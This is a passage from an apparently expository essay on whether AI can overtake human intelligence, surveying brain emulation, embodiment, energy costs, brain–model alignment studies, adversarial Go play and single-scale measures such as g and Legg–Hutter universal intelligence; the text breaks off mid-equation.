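Seth claims much less about ability. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and accepts that "sufficiently accurate simulations may count as realisations" of it. But he also raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence might depend so closely on living tissue that no adequate simulation is feasible.

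Whether biological naturalism limits what machines can do depends on the version. In one version, described by Klatzmann and Doerig, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious. This implies nothing about performance, and they argue that no experiment could test it, because the machine would behave just like the person. In the other version, living tissue can process information in ways that no machine can. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). A claim that computers can't reach some necessary level of sophistication is relevant to forecasts, and a sufficiently capable machine could refute it.

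Consciousness and intelligence may still be connected in practice. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat them as separate in principle but find that the features theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to need. Seth is a co-author, though not all the co-authors share every view in the paper. If the overlap is real, machines may become better candidates for consciousness as they become more capable, but that is no reason to expect them to be less capable.

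### Replacing neurons one at a time

Defenders of the computational view often reply with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon part that always gives the same output for the same input, and the person behaves exactly as before. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. Many people find it hard to believe that consciousness could disappear along the way without any change in what the person said or did.

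Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that this thought experiment begs the question. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it would change as the tissue was removed, whatever the person said. But the objection doesn't apply to ability, because the thought experiment stipulates that behaviour stays the same.

The stipulation itself is easier to challenge. The philosopher Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes straight through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues more generally that silicon parts would inevitably change both the brain's inner workings and the person's behaviour.

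These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could build exact replacements, but inexact ones may behave differently and be just as competent. Existing implants offer limited evidence for this. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical pulses, and many deaf people can follow speech with them although the signal is much coarser than a healthy ear's. Klatzmann and Doerig mention a blind patient who had simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual cortex with electrodes. In both cases, however, living tissue does most of the processing.

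### Worms, flies and mice

Emulation would reproduce a brain's working parts in software. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style convincingly. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

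The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Nearly forty years later, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) described simulations of its whole nervous system as recent, imperfect and limited to a few behaviours. One 2024 model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but a real worm also learns to associate smells with food. Researchers still lack much of the data they would need for a complete emulation. A leading set of recordings from freely moving worms covers only about 150 neurons, at fewer than two measurements per second.

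Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains a very simple model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts responded, as they do in a real fly. Wiring alone can therefore account for some behaviour, at least in an animal whose brain varies little from one individual to the next.

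In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a fly brain model with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses controlling a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its synapses.

In September, the Janelia research campus, Google and partners released a connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that programmers soon had it playing the video game Doom. Mineault examined the source code he could find for such demonstrations. He concluded that most of them didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement,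 and that in some the connectome was irrelevant because software trained on top of it performed the task.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. Worms have no legs, so they trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence that software works as a fly's brain does. The experiment is also an extreme example of achieving a similar end by different means.

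Mammals are much further off. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The equivalent human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain. Mapping recently cost around $100 per neuron in young zebrafish, down from about $16,500 for the original worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost over $8 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace. Researchers have run simulations on nearly the scale of a human brain, but with greatly simplified biology.

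So a forecast that human-level AI will soon be built by copying a human brain has little support. Forecasts based on trained networks don't depend on copying one.

### Do machines need bodies?

Some cognitive scientists object that even a perfect software simulation of a brain would lack something, because intelligence develops through a body that acts in the world. Seth suggests that bodies may support some abilities that are difficult to simulate. Researchers can test this claim because it is about ability.

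The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's paradox, as people now call it, is that what seems hard to us is often easy for machines, and the reverse. He argued that animals' perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, and we notice the effort it takes because we aren't very good at it.

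A shortage of data may also explain part of the gap today. People have written an enormous amount of text, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in a person's fingers as they tie a shoelace. Robots also practice slowly and can break things when they make mistakes.

Robots have nonetheless improved a good deal. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. But Olin-Ammentorp observed the same year that natural environments remain difficult for machines. In 2026, robots are still far from replacing a plumber who works in a different house every day.

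Language models write working software and solve advanced mathematical problems without ever having had a body, which is strong evidence that a system doesn't need its own body for abstract work. Bodies may still have been necessary indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the training text. A model can explain how to ride a bicycle because cyclists have described it, but those descriptions are not enough for it to steer a bicycle. A forecast therefore needs separate dates for desk work and physical work, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

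### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this with El Capitan, the most powerful supercomputer at the time of writing, which uses about 29.6 megawatts, or 1.5 million times as much. But a supercomputer isn't doing a brain's job, so we can learn little about AI from the ratio. The paper also surveys systems in which living neurons on electrodes do part of the computing. If tissue has an advantage that silicon can't copy, engineers could try to use the tissue itself.

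Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that brains and language models use per word. People speak about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word. Twelve language models in a public benchmark, running on Nvidia's data-centre chips, generally used less than that. The human figure includes everything else the brain does at the time, such as seeing, but not the rest of the body. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, raises the figure to 30 joules per word.

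The models' efficiency depends on serving many people at once. A chip spends energy fetching the model's weights from memory, and a batch of requests can share that cost. For a batch of b requests, the energy per token is roughly

E = m + k/b

where k is the cost of fetching the weights and m is the additional cost of each request. If k were 30 joules and m were 0.5, a single user's token would take 30.5 joules, but in a batch of 100 each token would take only 0.8. A brain needs no such sharing.

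At 1 joule per token and two tokens per word, a model uses 200 joules to write a 100-word answer, while a person's brain uses 600 joules in the time it takes to say it. But many current models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 10,200 joules, enough to run a brain for eight and a half minutes. The model is then less efficient than the brain if a person could think of the answer and say it in less time than that. A full comparison would also include the energy used for cooling and idle machines, and the energy used to grow the person's food.

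The brain's energy advantage is much clearer in training. A person using 100 watts for 25 years consumes about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with the energy needed to train a model of 10 billion weights, small by current standards. Training larger models has taken thousands of megawatt-hours, and one thousand would cover about 46 such upbringings. The comparison leaves out evolution, failed training runs and the manufacture of chips. It also leaves out that millions of people can use one trained model, while every child has to learn from the beginning. But a person keeps learning from each day's experience, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

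High energy use makes a machine more expensive to run but no less capable. A system that drew 10 kilowatts, 500 times as much as a brain, would use a dollar's worth of electricity per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far below most wages, though the chips cost a good deal more than the electricity. Energy is a tighter limit for robots. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could run a brain for 50 hours, but it would run a 700-watt data-centre chip for less than an hour and a half, even if the robot never moved. Designers therefore have to give robots smaller models or connect them to a data centre by radio.

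## How brains and trained networks solve the same tasks

In its strong sense, premise 4 requires that brains and computers use different procedures. Whether they do depends on the task. Simple addition is a good first example because researchers know in some detail how a circuit, a person and a language model each do it.

### One sum worked three ways

To add 36 and 59, a digital adder stores them in binary, as 100100 and 111011. The simplest kind works through the columns from the right. In each column, the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and it carries a 1 to the next column if at least two of them are. Here the first five columns each contain a single 1, so each gives 1 and carries nothing. The sixth contains two 1s, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The result is 1011111, or 95.

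A person with a pencil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The number base and the material are different, but the procedure is much the same.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds 36 and 59. The paper breaks the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and traces which features influenced the answer. It identifies two paths that run at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, using a memorised rule that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

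When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe sums from people's written descriptions, and separately learned to do them. People's accounts of themselves can be wrong in a similar way. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and then said they had chosen it for its quality.

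The model also uses the memorised entry for 6 and 9 when nobody has asked for a sum. The same feature is active when it predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps to produce the answer, although the researchers caution that their method captures only part of what the model does.

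The chip carried out billions of exact additions and multiplications to produce "95", but none of them had to be 36 + 59. Those operations ran the network, which found the answer by combining an estimate with a memorised table. So even if Premise 1 is completely right about the chip, we can infer very little from it about the procedure a trained network has learned.

The model's method partly resembles how people add. Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia found in 1978 that people reject a wrong sum faster when it is far from the right answer, which suggests that they too have a rough sense of how large the answer should be. A model that writes out its working can also carry the 1, as a schoolchild does.

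### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can't trace a sentence through a brain the way Anthropic traced an addition problem through a model, so they give people and a language model the same text and record both the people's brain activity and the numbers inside the model. For each point in the brain, they fit a weighted sum of the model's numbers to the recorded activity on part of the text, then test it on the rest. The score is the correlation, r, between the predicted and recorded activity.

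Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest score it could expect is the noise ceiling. If S is the variance of the part of the signal that the text causes, N is the variance of the noise, and researchers average n recordings, then

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

With S = 1, N = 9 and a single recording, the ceiling is √(1/10), or about 0.32. Averaging nine recordings raises it to about 0.71. Researchers usually divide a model's score by the ceiling, so a score of 100% means the model does as well as the noise allows.

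Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues made this approach famous with *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They tested 43 models on three sets of recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT2-xl, scored close to 100% of the ceiling on two sets and 32% on the third. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. The researchers concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language.

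The ceilings for those two sets were correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17, so a model that scores 100% accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings in the first set and about 3% in the second. The ceiling is also an estimate. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the common methods set it too low in various circumstances, which makes models look better than they are. A model with a correlation of 0.30 scores 94% if the ceiling is 0.32 but only 75% if it is 0.40.

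The 2021 results also had a more basic problem with how the data were split. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The original study had divided the sentences at random, so some test sentences were next to training sentences from the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can score well just by treating neighbouring moments as similar. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that did only that and used no linguistic information, and it did about as well as GPT2-xl or better on all three sets.

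When Hadidi and colleagues kept whole passages together in dividing the data, the model without language scored zero and GPT2-xl still scored above zero. But a few simple features accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-xl could explain: the position of a word or sentence in the text, the rate at which words came, and, for one set of recordings, a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores its context. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer reliably predicted brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to the whole field. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had divided its data at random.

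### Newer recordings

Some of the better evidence comes from epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded ten patients listening to a 30-minute podcast and tested their predictions on continuous, held-back stretches. The language models' internal activations predicted brain activity much better than fixed word lists or features of the sound did. Predictions improved with model size up to about 7 billion weights.

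*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compared the timing of brain activity with the order of layers in GPT2-xl, which passes each word through 48 layers in sequence. In a language region at the front of the brain, the early layers best matched activity soon after a word began, and deeper layers best matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.85. There was no clear pattern near the early auditory cortex. These results are for words that the model had predicted correctly. They suggest that both systems process a word in a roughly similar order, but this is coarse evidence about procedure, because two systems can follow a similar order and still perform different computations at each stage.

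Outside the language areas, the match is weaker. *TRIBE* (2025) predicted brain scans of people watching films. The correlation between its predictions and the scans averaged 0.54 of the noise ceiling, and came near the ceiling only in the areas that handle sound and language. Because explained variance depends on the square of the correlation, this is about 30% of the explainable variance, rather than the 54% the paper gives.

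Beyond a certain size, larger models mostly stop fitting brain data better, which suggests that networks do not steadily become more like brains as they become more capable. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and found no systematic gain between models with about 7 billion weights and models with about 14 billion. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that 3 billion weights were enough. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found the same levelling off in networks that process images.

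*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that larger language models are worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read each word. A likely reason is that larger models have been trained on so much text that they easily predict rare names and phrases, which slow people down. So past a certain size, models have become much more capable without becoming measurably more like brains, though the brain recordings may be too crude to show any further likeness.

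*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard. A model's numbers had to predict brain activity better than random numbers and better than the same numbers shifted in time. They also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains and pass two further tests. None of the 146 cases passed. Artificial data with a known signal did pass, so the tests could detect a match. But in one of the three main sets of recordings, even one person's brain failed to match another's well enough, so a model's failure there is weak evidence that it works differently from a brain.

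Researchers also disagree about what a good match would mean. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth point out that a model's middle layers match the brain best, although its last layers are best at predicting the next word. They suggest that predicting words may simply be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could have found the same features by learning something else.

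### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

The clearest case of a shared procedure is in vision. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm to describe photographs using as few active units as possible, and its units came to respond to edges in much the same way. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs also develop edge detectors in their first layer, without anyone designing them. Edges are an efficient way to describe natural scenes, which is why very different systems come to detect them.

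Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow, they converge on what *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes as "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from words or from pictures. To test it, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Two matches gave a score of 0.2. Better language models scored higher, but the highest average score was about 0.16. This is far above the 0.01 expected by chance but well short of the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether to call it strong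 agreement.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence is much weaker than later work assumed. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may be any other dogs, but among millions they would have to be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. The models agree far less at that level of detail. The researchers conclude that the models share a coarse structure and that nobody has shown that they converge on the details. They also found that agreement no longer rises with the strength of recent language models.

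*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains. It predicts that if brains and networks are converging on the same representations, whatever makes networks agree with one another should also make them agree with brains. The levelling off in brain scores counts against that prediction. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looked for a shared structure in brain scans of different people, and could translate between the scans without matching up the pictures each person had seen. This is evidence that people's brains resemble each other, but it doesn't test whether they resemble networks.

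### Predicting people's choices

A model can also imitate people's behavior rather than their brain activity. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training a 70-billion-weight language model from Meta on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, such as which of two slot machines to play next.

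Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original model did. In almost every experiment, it also outperformed the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. It still predicted well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, such as by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Its internal activations also matched brain scans better than the original model's did, although its training included no scans.

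These results show that a trained network can reproduce much of human behaviour, including the mistakes, though not necessarily by human means. Centaur learned which choices people make without acquiring the limits that help explain those choices. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and several colleagues gave it a memory test in which people typically manage about seven digits, and it recalled as many as 256. Centaur has the whole list in its input, and nothing makes it forget any of the digits. They also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which is too fast for human nerves.

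Bowers and a larger group had already argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a network can predict brain activity well without working the way the brain does. Similarly, a pendulum clock predicts the reading on a quartz watch almost perfectly, though their mechanisms have nothing in common. In photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, so a network that recognised cats by their fur could predict the activity of a brain that recognises them by their outline. To find out which feature each one uses, researchers have to run experiments that separate shape from texture, as psychologists do. Bowers and colleagues argued that the networks with the best prediction scores explained very few of the results of such experiments.

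Tal Golan and colleagues replied that researchers can use networks to express many different hypotheses. If one network fails an experiment, researchers can change its design or training and try again. This is a good defence of networks as a research tool, but in making it, Golan and colleagues concede that a high prediction score doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

### Cats with elephant skin

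In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment of the kind Bowers wanted. They altered photographs so that, for example, a cat's outline was filled with elephant skin, then had people and networks classify the images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network. The network recognised cats very well in ordinary photographs, so it had been getting the same results as people by a different method.

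The difference depended heavily on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same design of network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, it chose the shape 81% of the time. In 2023 a Google vision model with 22 billion weights reached 87%, and the image generator Imagen, when used to classify pictures, chose the shape 99% of the time. Citing the texture result in 2019 as proof of how computers see would therefore have been generalising from one way of training them.

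Even with a matching preference for shapes, two systems may find different pictures difficult. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in 2020 with a standard formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 90% of the pictures right. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of them. κ measures agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 if they agree on 82% and 0.5 if they agree on 91%. The researchers found that people tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as other people, and networks on the same pictures as other networks. Agreement between people and networks was only slightly above chance, a difference that accuracy scores didn't show.

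### How to beat a Go program

Programs have played the board game Go better than the best humans since 2016 or 2017. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program purely to find positions that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, handled badly. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the new program.

A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling all the empty points next to it. The second program let KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept rating its ring as safe until it was too late to save the ring. A reasonable player would see the danger by counting the empty points. One plausible explanation is that the network passes information from stone to stone, using a learned method that fails when the stones form a loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the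 strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to fix the weakness, including a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

So KataGo judges whether stones are safe by a different method from the one people use, but the method usually gives the right answer, and KataGo still beats every human player in ordinary games. The comparison is also a little unfair, because Wang's program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. Nobody can play millions of games against a human champion who forgets each one, but if someone could, they might find strange weaknesses in the champion too.

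### A child's words and a model's tokens

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if every word takes two tokens, that is 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the 100 million estimated for a child.

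The ratio exaggerates the gap in efficiency, because the model learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages, while the child learned one or two languages and what a typical thirteen-year-old knows. The best BabyLM entries, trained on 100 million words or fewer, did well on tests of English grammar. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. But sight can't be the main explanation, because blind children learn to speak fluently too. A large gap probably remains, which suggests that models and children learn differently.

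Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, while Llama 3 has 405 billion weights. The brain has far more connections than Llama 3 and far less language to train them with, and Geoffrey Hinton has argued that its learning procedure may be suited to that situation.

Biologists also know of no wiring that could give every synapse the exact correction that training gives every weight. Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the brain's many feedback connections might deliver a rough version of this correction. If they are right, the two kinds of learning are more alike than they look, but nobody has shown that the cortex works this way.

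### Questions that are easy for people

The tasks a system fails can also reveal something about how it works. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy. One requires counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

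The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

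The exam is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also required only that a majority of people could do each task, and people who had to answer every variant correctly several times in a row would sometimes slip too. The kind of mistake stands out more, and it fits Moravec's paradox, since models that write advanced proofs are less reliable at looking carefully at a picture of mugs. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses. These models must take in pictures somewhat differently from people, even where their answers agree.

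### Alike at which level?

In Marr's terms, people and trained networks are most alike at the computational level. Both can add, recognise a cat or work out what a sentence implies. But training may reward a network for something narrower than what people care about, as it did when the network could identify a cat by its fur alone.

At the algorithmic level, how similar brains and trained networks are depends on the task and on how closely one looks. Both use edge detectors, seem to process a word in a roughly similar order, and treat dogs as more like other dogs than like teapots. In finer detail, their procedures often differ, as they do in Claude's addition and KataGo's judgement of a ring of stones. They probably differ more in how they learn than in how they use what they have learned, but learning is also the part of the brain's method that biologists understand least. At the implementation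 level, chips and living tissue have very little in common.

Premise 4 is therefore right that brains and computers are made of different material, and partly right that they use different procedures. "Fundamentally different" is too strong for vision and language, where the procedures have some resemblance, though the evidence isn't good enough to say how much.

Two systems can be judged by the same standard even if they use different procedures, just as people can. Children who train on an abacus learn to add in their heads by picturing themselves moving the beads, instead of carrying digits as in the schoolbook method. They can still take the same arithmetic test as children who learned the schoolbook method, and a teacher can mark both groups with the same answer sheet.

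## Whether intelligence is a single scale

Answers in arithmetic can be marked right or wrong, but intelligence covers many tasks, and a machine can be better than people at some and worse at others. Premise 5 of Ogilvy's argument is that one thing can overtake another only if both are on one track. Whether that is true depends on what "overtake" means.

### What "overtake" can mean

A machine could overtake people the way one runner overtakes another only if intelligence, like distance, could be measured on a single scale. "Overtake" could also mean reaching a higher weighted average across tasks, which requires somebody to decide how much each task counts. Or it could mean dominance, where the machine is at least as good as people on every task that counts and better on some.

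Suppose a person and a machine take tests in translation, programming and household repairs, and engineers later improve the machine's repairs.

| | Translation | Programming | Repairs | Average, equal weights | Average, repairs count for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 48.8 |
| Improved machine | 95 | 90 | 55 | 80.0 | 66.3 |

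The original machine is ahead if the three tests count equally, but behind if repairs count for 70% and the other two tests split the rest evenly. The ranking reverses when repairs count for about 58%. The right weights depend on what someone wants done, so they can't be determined from the scores alone.

The improved machine is ahead of the person on all three tests, so it is also ahead on every weighted average, and nobody has to decide how much repairs count relative to programming. The tests don't need comparable units either, because each comparison is within one test. But dominance is a demanding standard. If the machine had scored 49 on repairs, it would not have dominated the person, however good its translations were.

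So premise 5 holds for overtaking on a single scale but not for dominance, which requires only that both sides can attempt the same tasks. A critic could still be right that forecasters have a single scale in mind, and some researchers think one exists.

### The g factor

The best evidence for a single scale comes from human test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that one general factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them.

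Statisticians look for such a factor by calculating the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The general factor, g, is the single factor that explains the most variation in a set of test scores. With five unrelated tests, it explains only 20% of the variation. If every pair of those five tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 60%. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the figure for human tests is typically 40–60%. Krakauer also reports that g factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts how well people do at school and work.

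Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor, g. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on a sample of many small, separate abilities, because any two tests would share some of them. Others think that abilities help one another grow. For example, reading well helps a child learn new words. On the last two accounts, g is a useful summary of a person's scores but not a single capacity that produces them.

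Whatever the cause, g describes differences *between people*, who have similar brains and learn many of the same things. It isn't evidence that a machine with a different design would show the same pattern. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can't define a word, so its arithmetic score doesn't predict its vocabulary.

### A formula for any agent

A scale that covers both people and machines would need a definition that doesn't start from human tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

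Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or a puzzle, including the rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The Σ adds up the results over every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

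Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The formula measures only what an agent achieves, regardless of how it works, so it allows comparisons "on a single scale". It also gives some sensible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has little weight in the formula and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps track of which actions bring rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, but they suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

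Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long file, but it can multiply an environment's weight in Υ by a million.

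In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. The reference machines in the proofs are contrived, and a sensible choice would avoid them, but no one has found a principled way to choose the right one.

So the measure is a weighted average over infinitely many tasks, and its weights are as open to dispute as those for repairs and translation. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity above 100 bits contribute almost nothing to the score, even though almost all environments are that complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight the environments.

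Dominance is also impossible if every computable environment counts as a task, as Leike and Hutter proved. For any agent and any rival that would at some point act differently, they could construct an environment in which the agent's choice at that point earns full reward forever and any other choice earns nothing. A machine that beat a particular person at everything useful would still lose to that person at a game that rewarded only doing what that person would have done. A forecaster who predicts dominance therefore has to say which tasks count.

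### DeepMind's continuum

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a recent Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) that describes a continuum of machine intelligence, which is in effect a single scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at roughly the level of the median person, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above that, and the theoretical maximum of the Legg–Hutter score is at the end.

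But the report's working definitions of AGI and ASI are based on tasks. An AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

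That is very close to dominance, with "virtually" added so that one odd task can't decide the matter. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the Legg–Hutter score literally, and they accept that the abilities of real systems may be "jagged" compared with people's. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Their definition of ASI doesn't depend on the existence of a continuum. The continuum instead supports the idea that a system can move smoothly from AGI towards ASI as it gets more computing power and better algorithms.

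### One number for each model

Researchers have also looked for a single scale in the scores of existing AI systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so they fitted this equation to the scores:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

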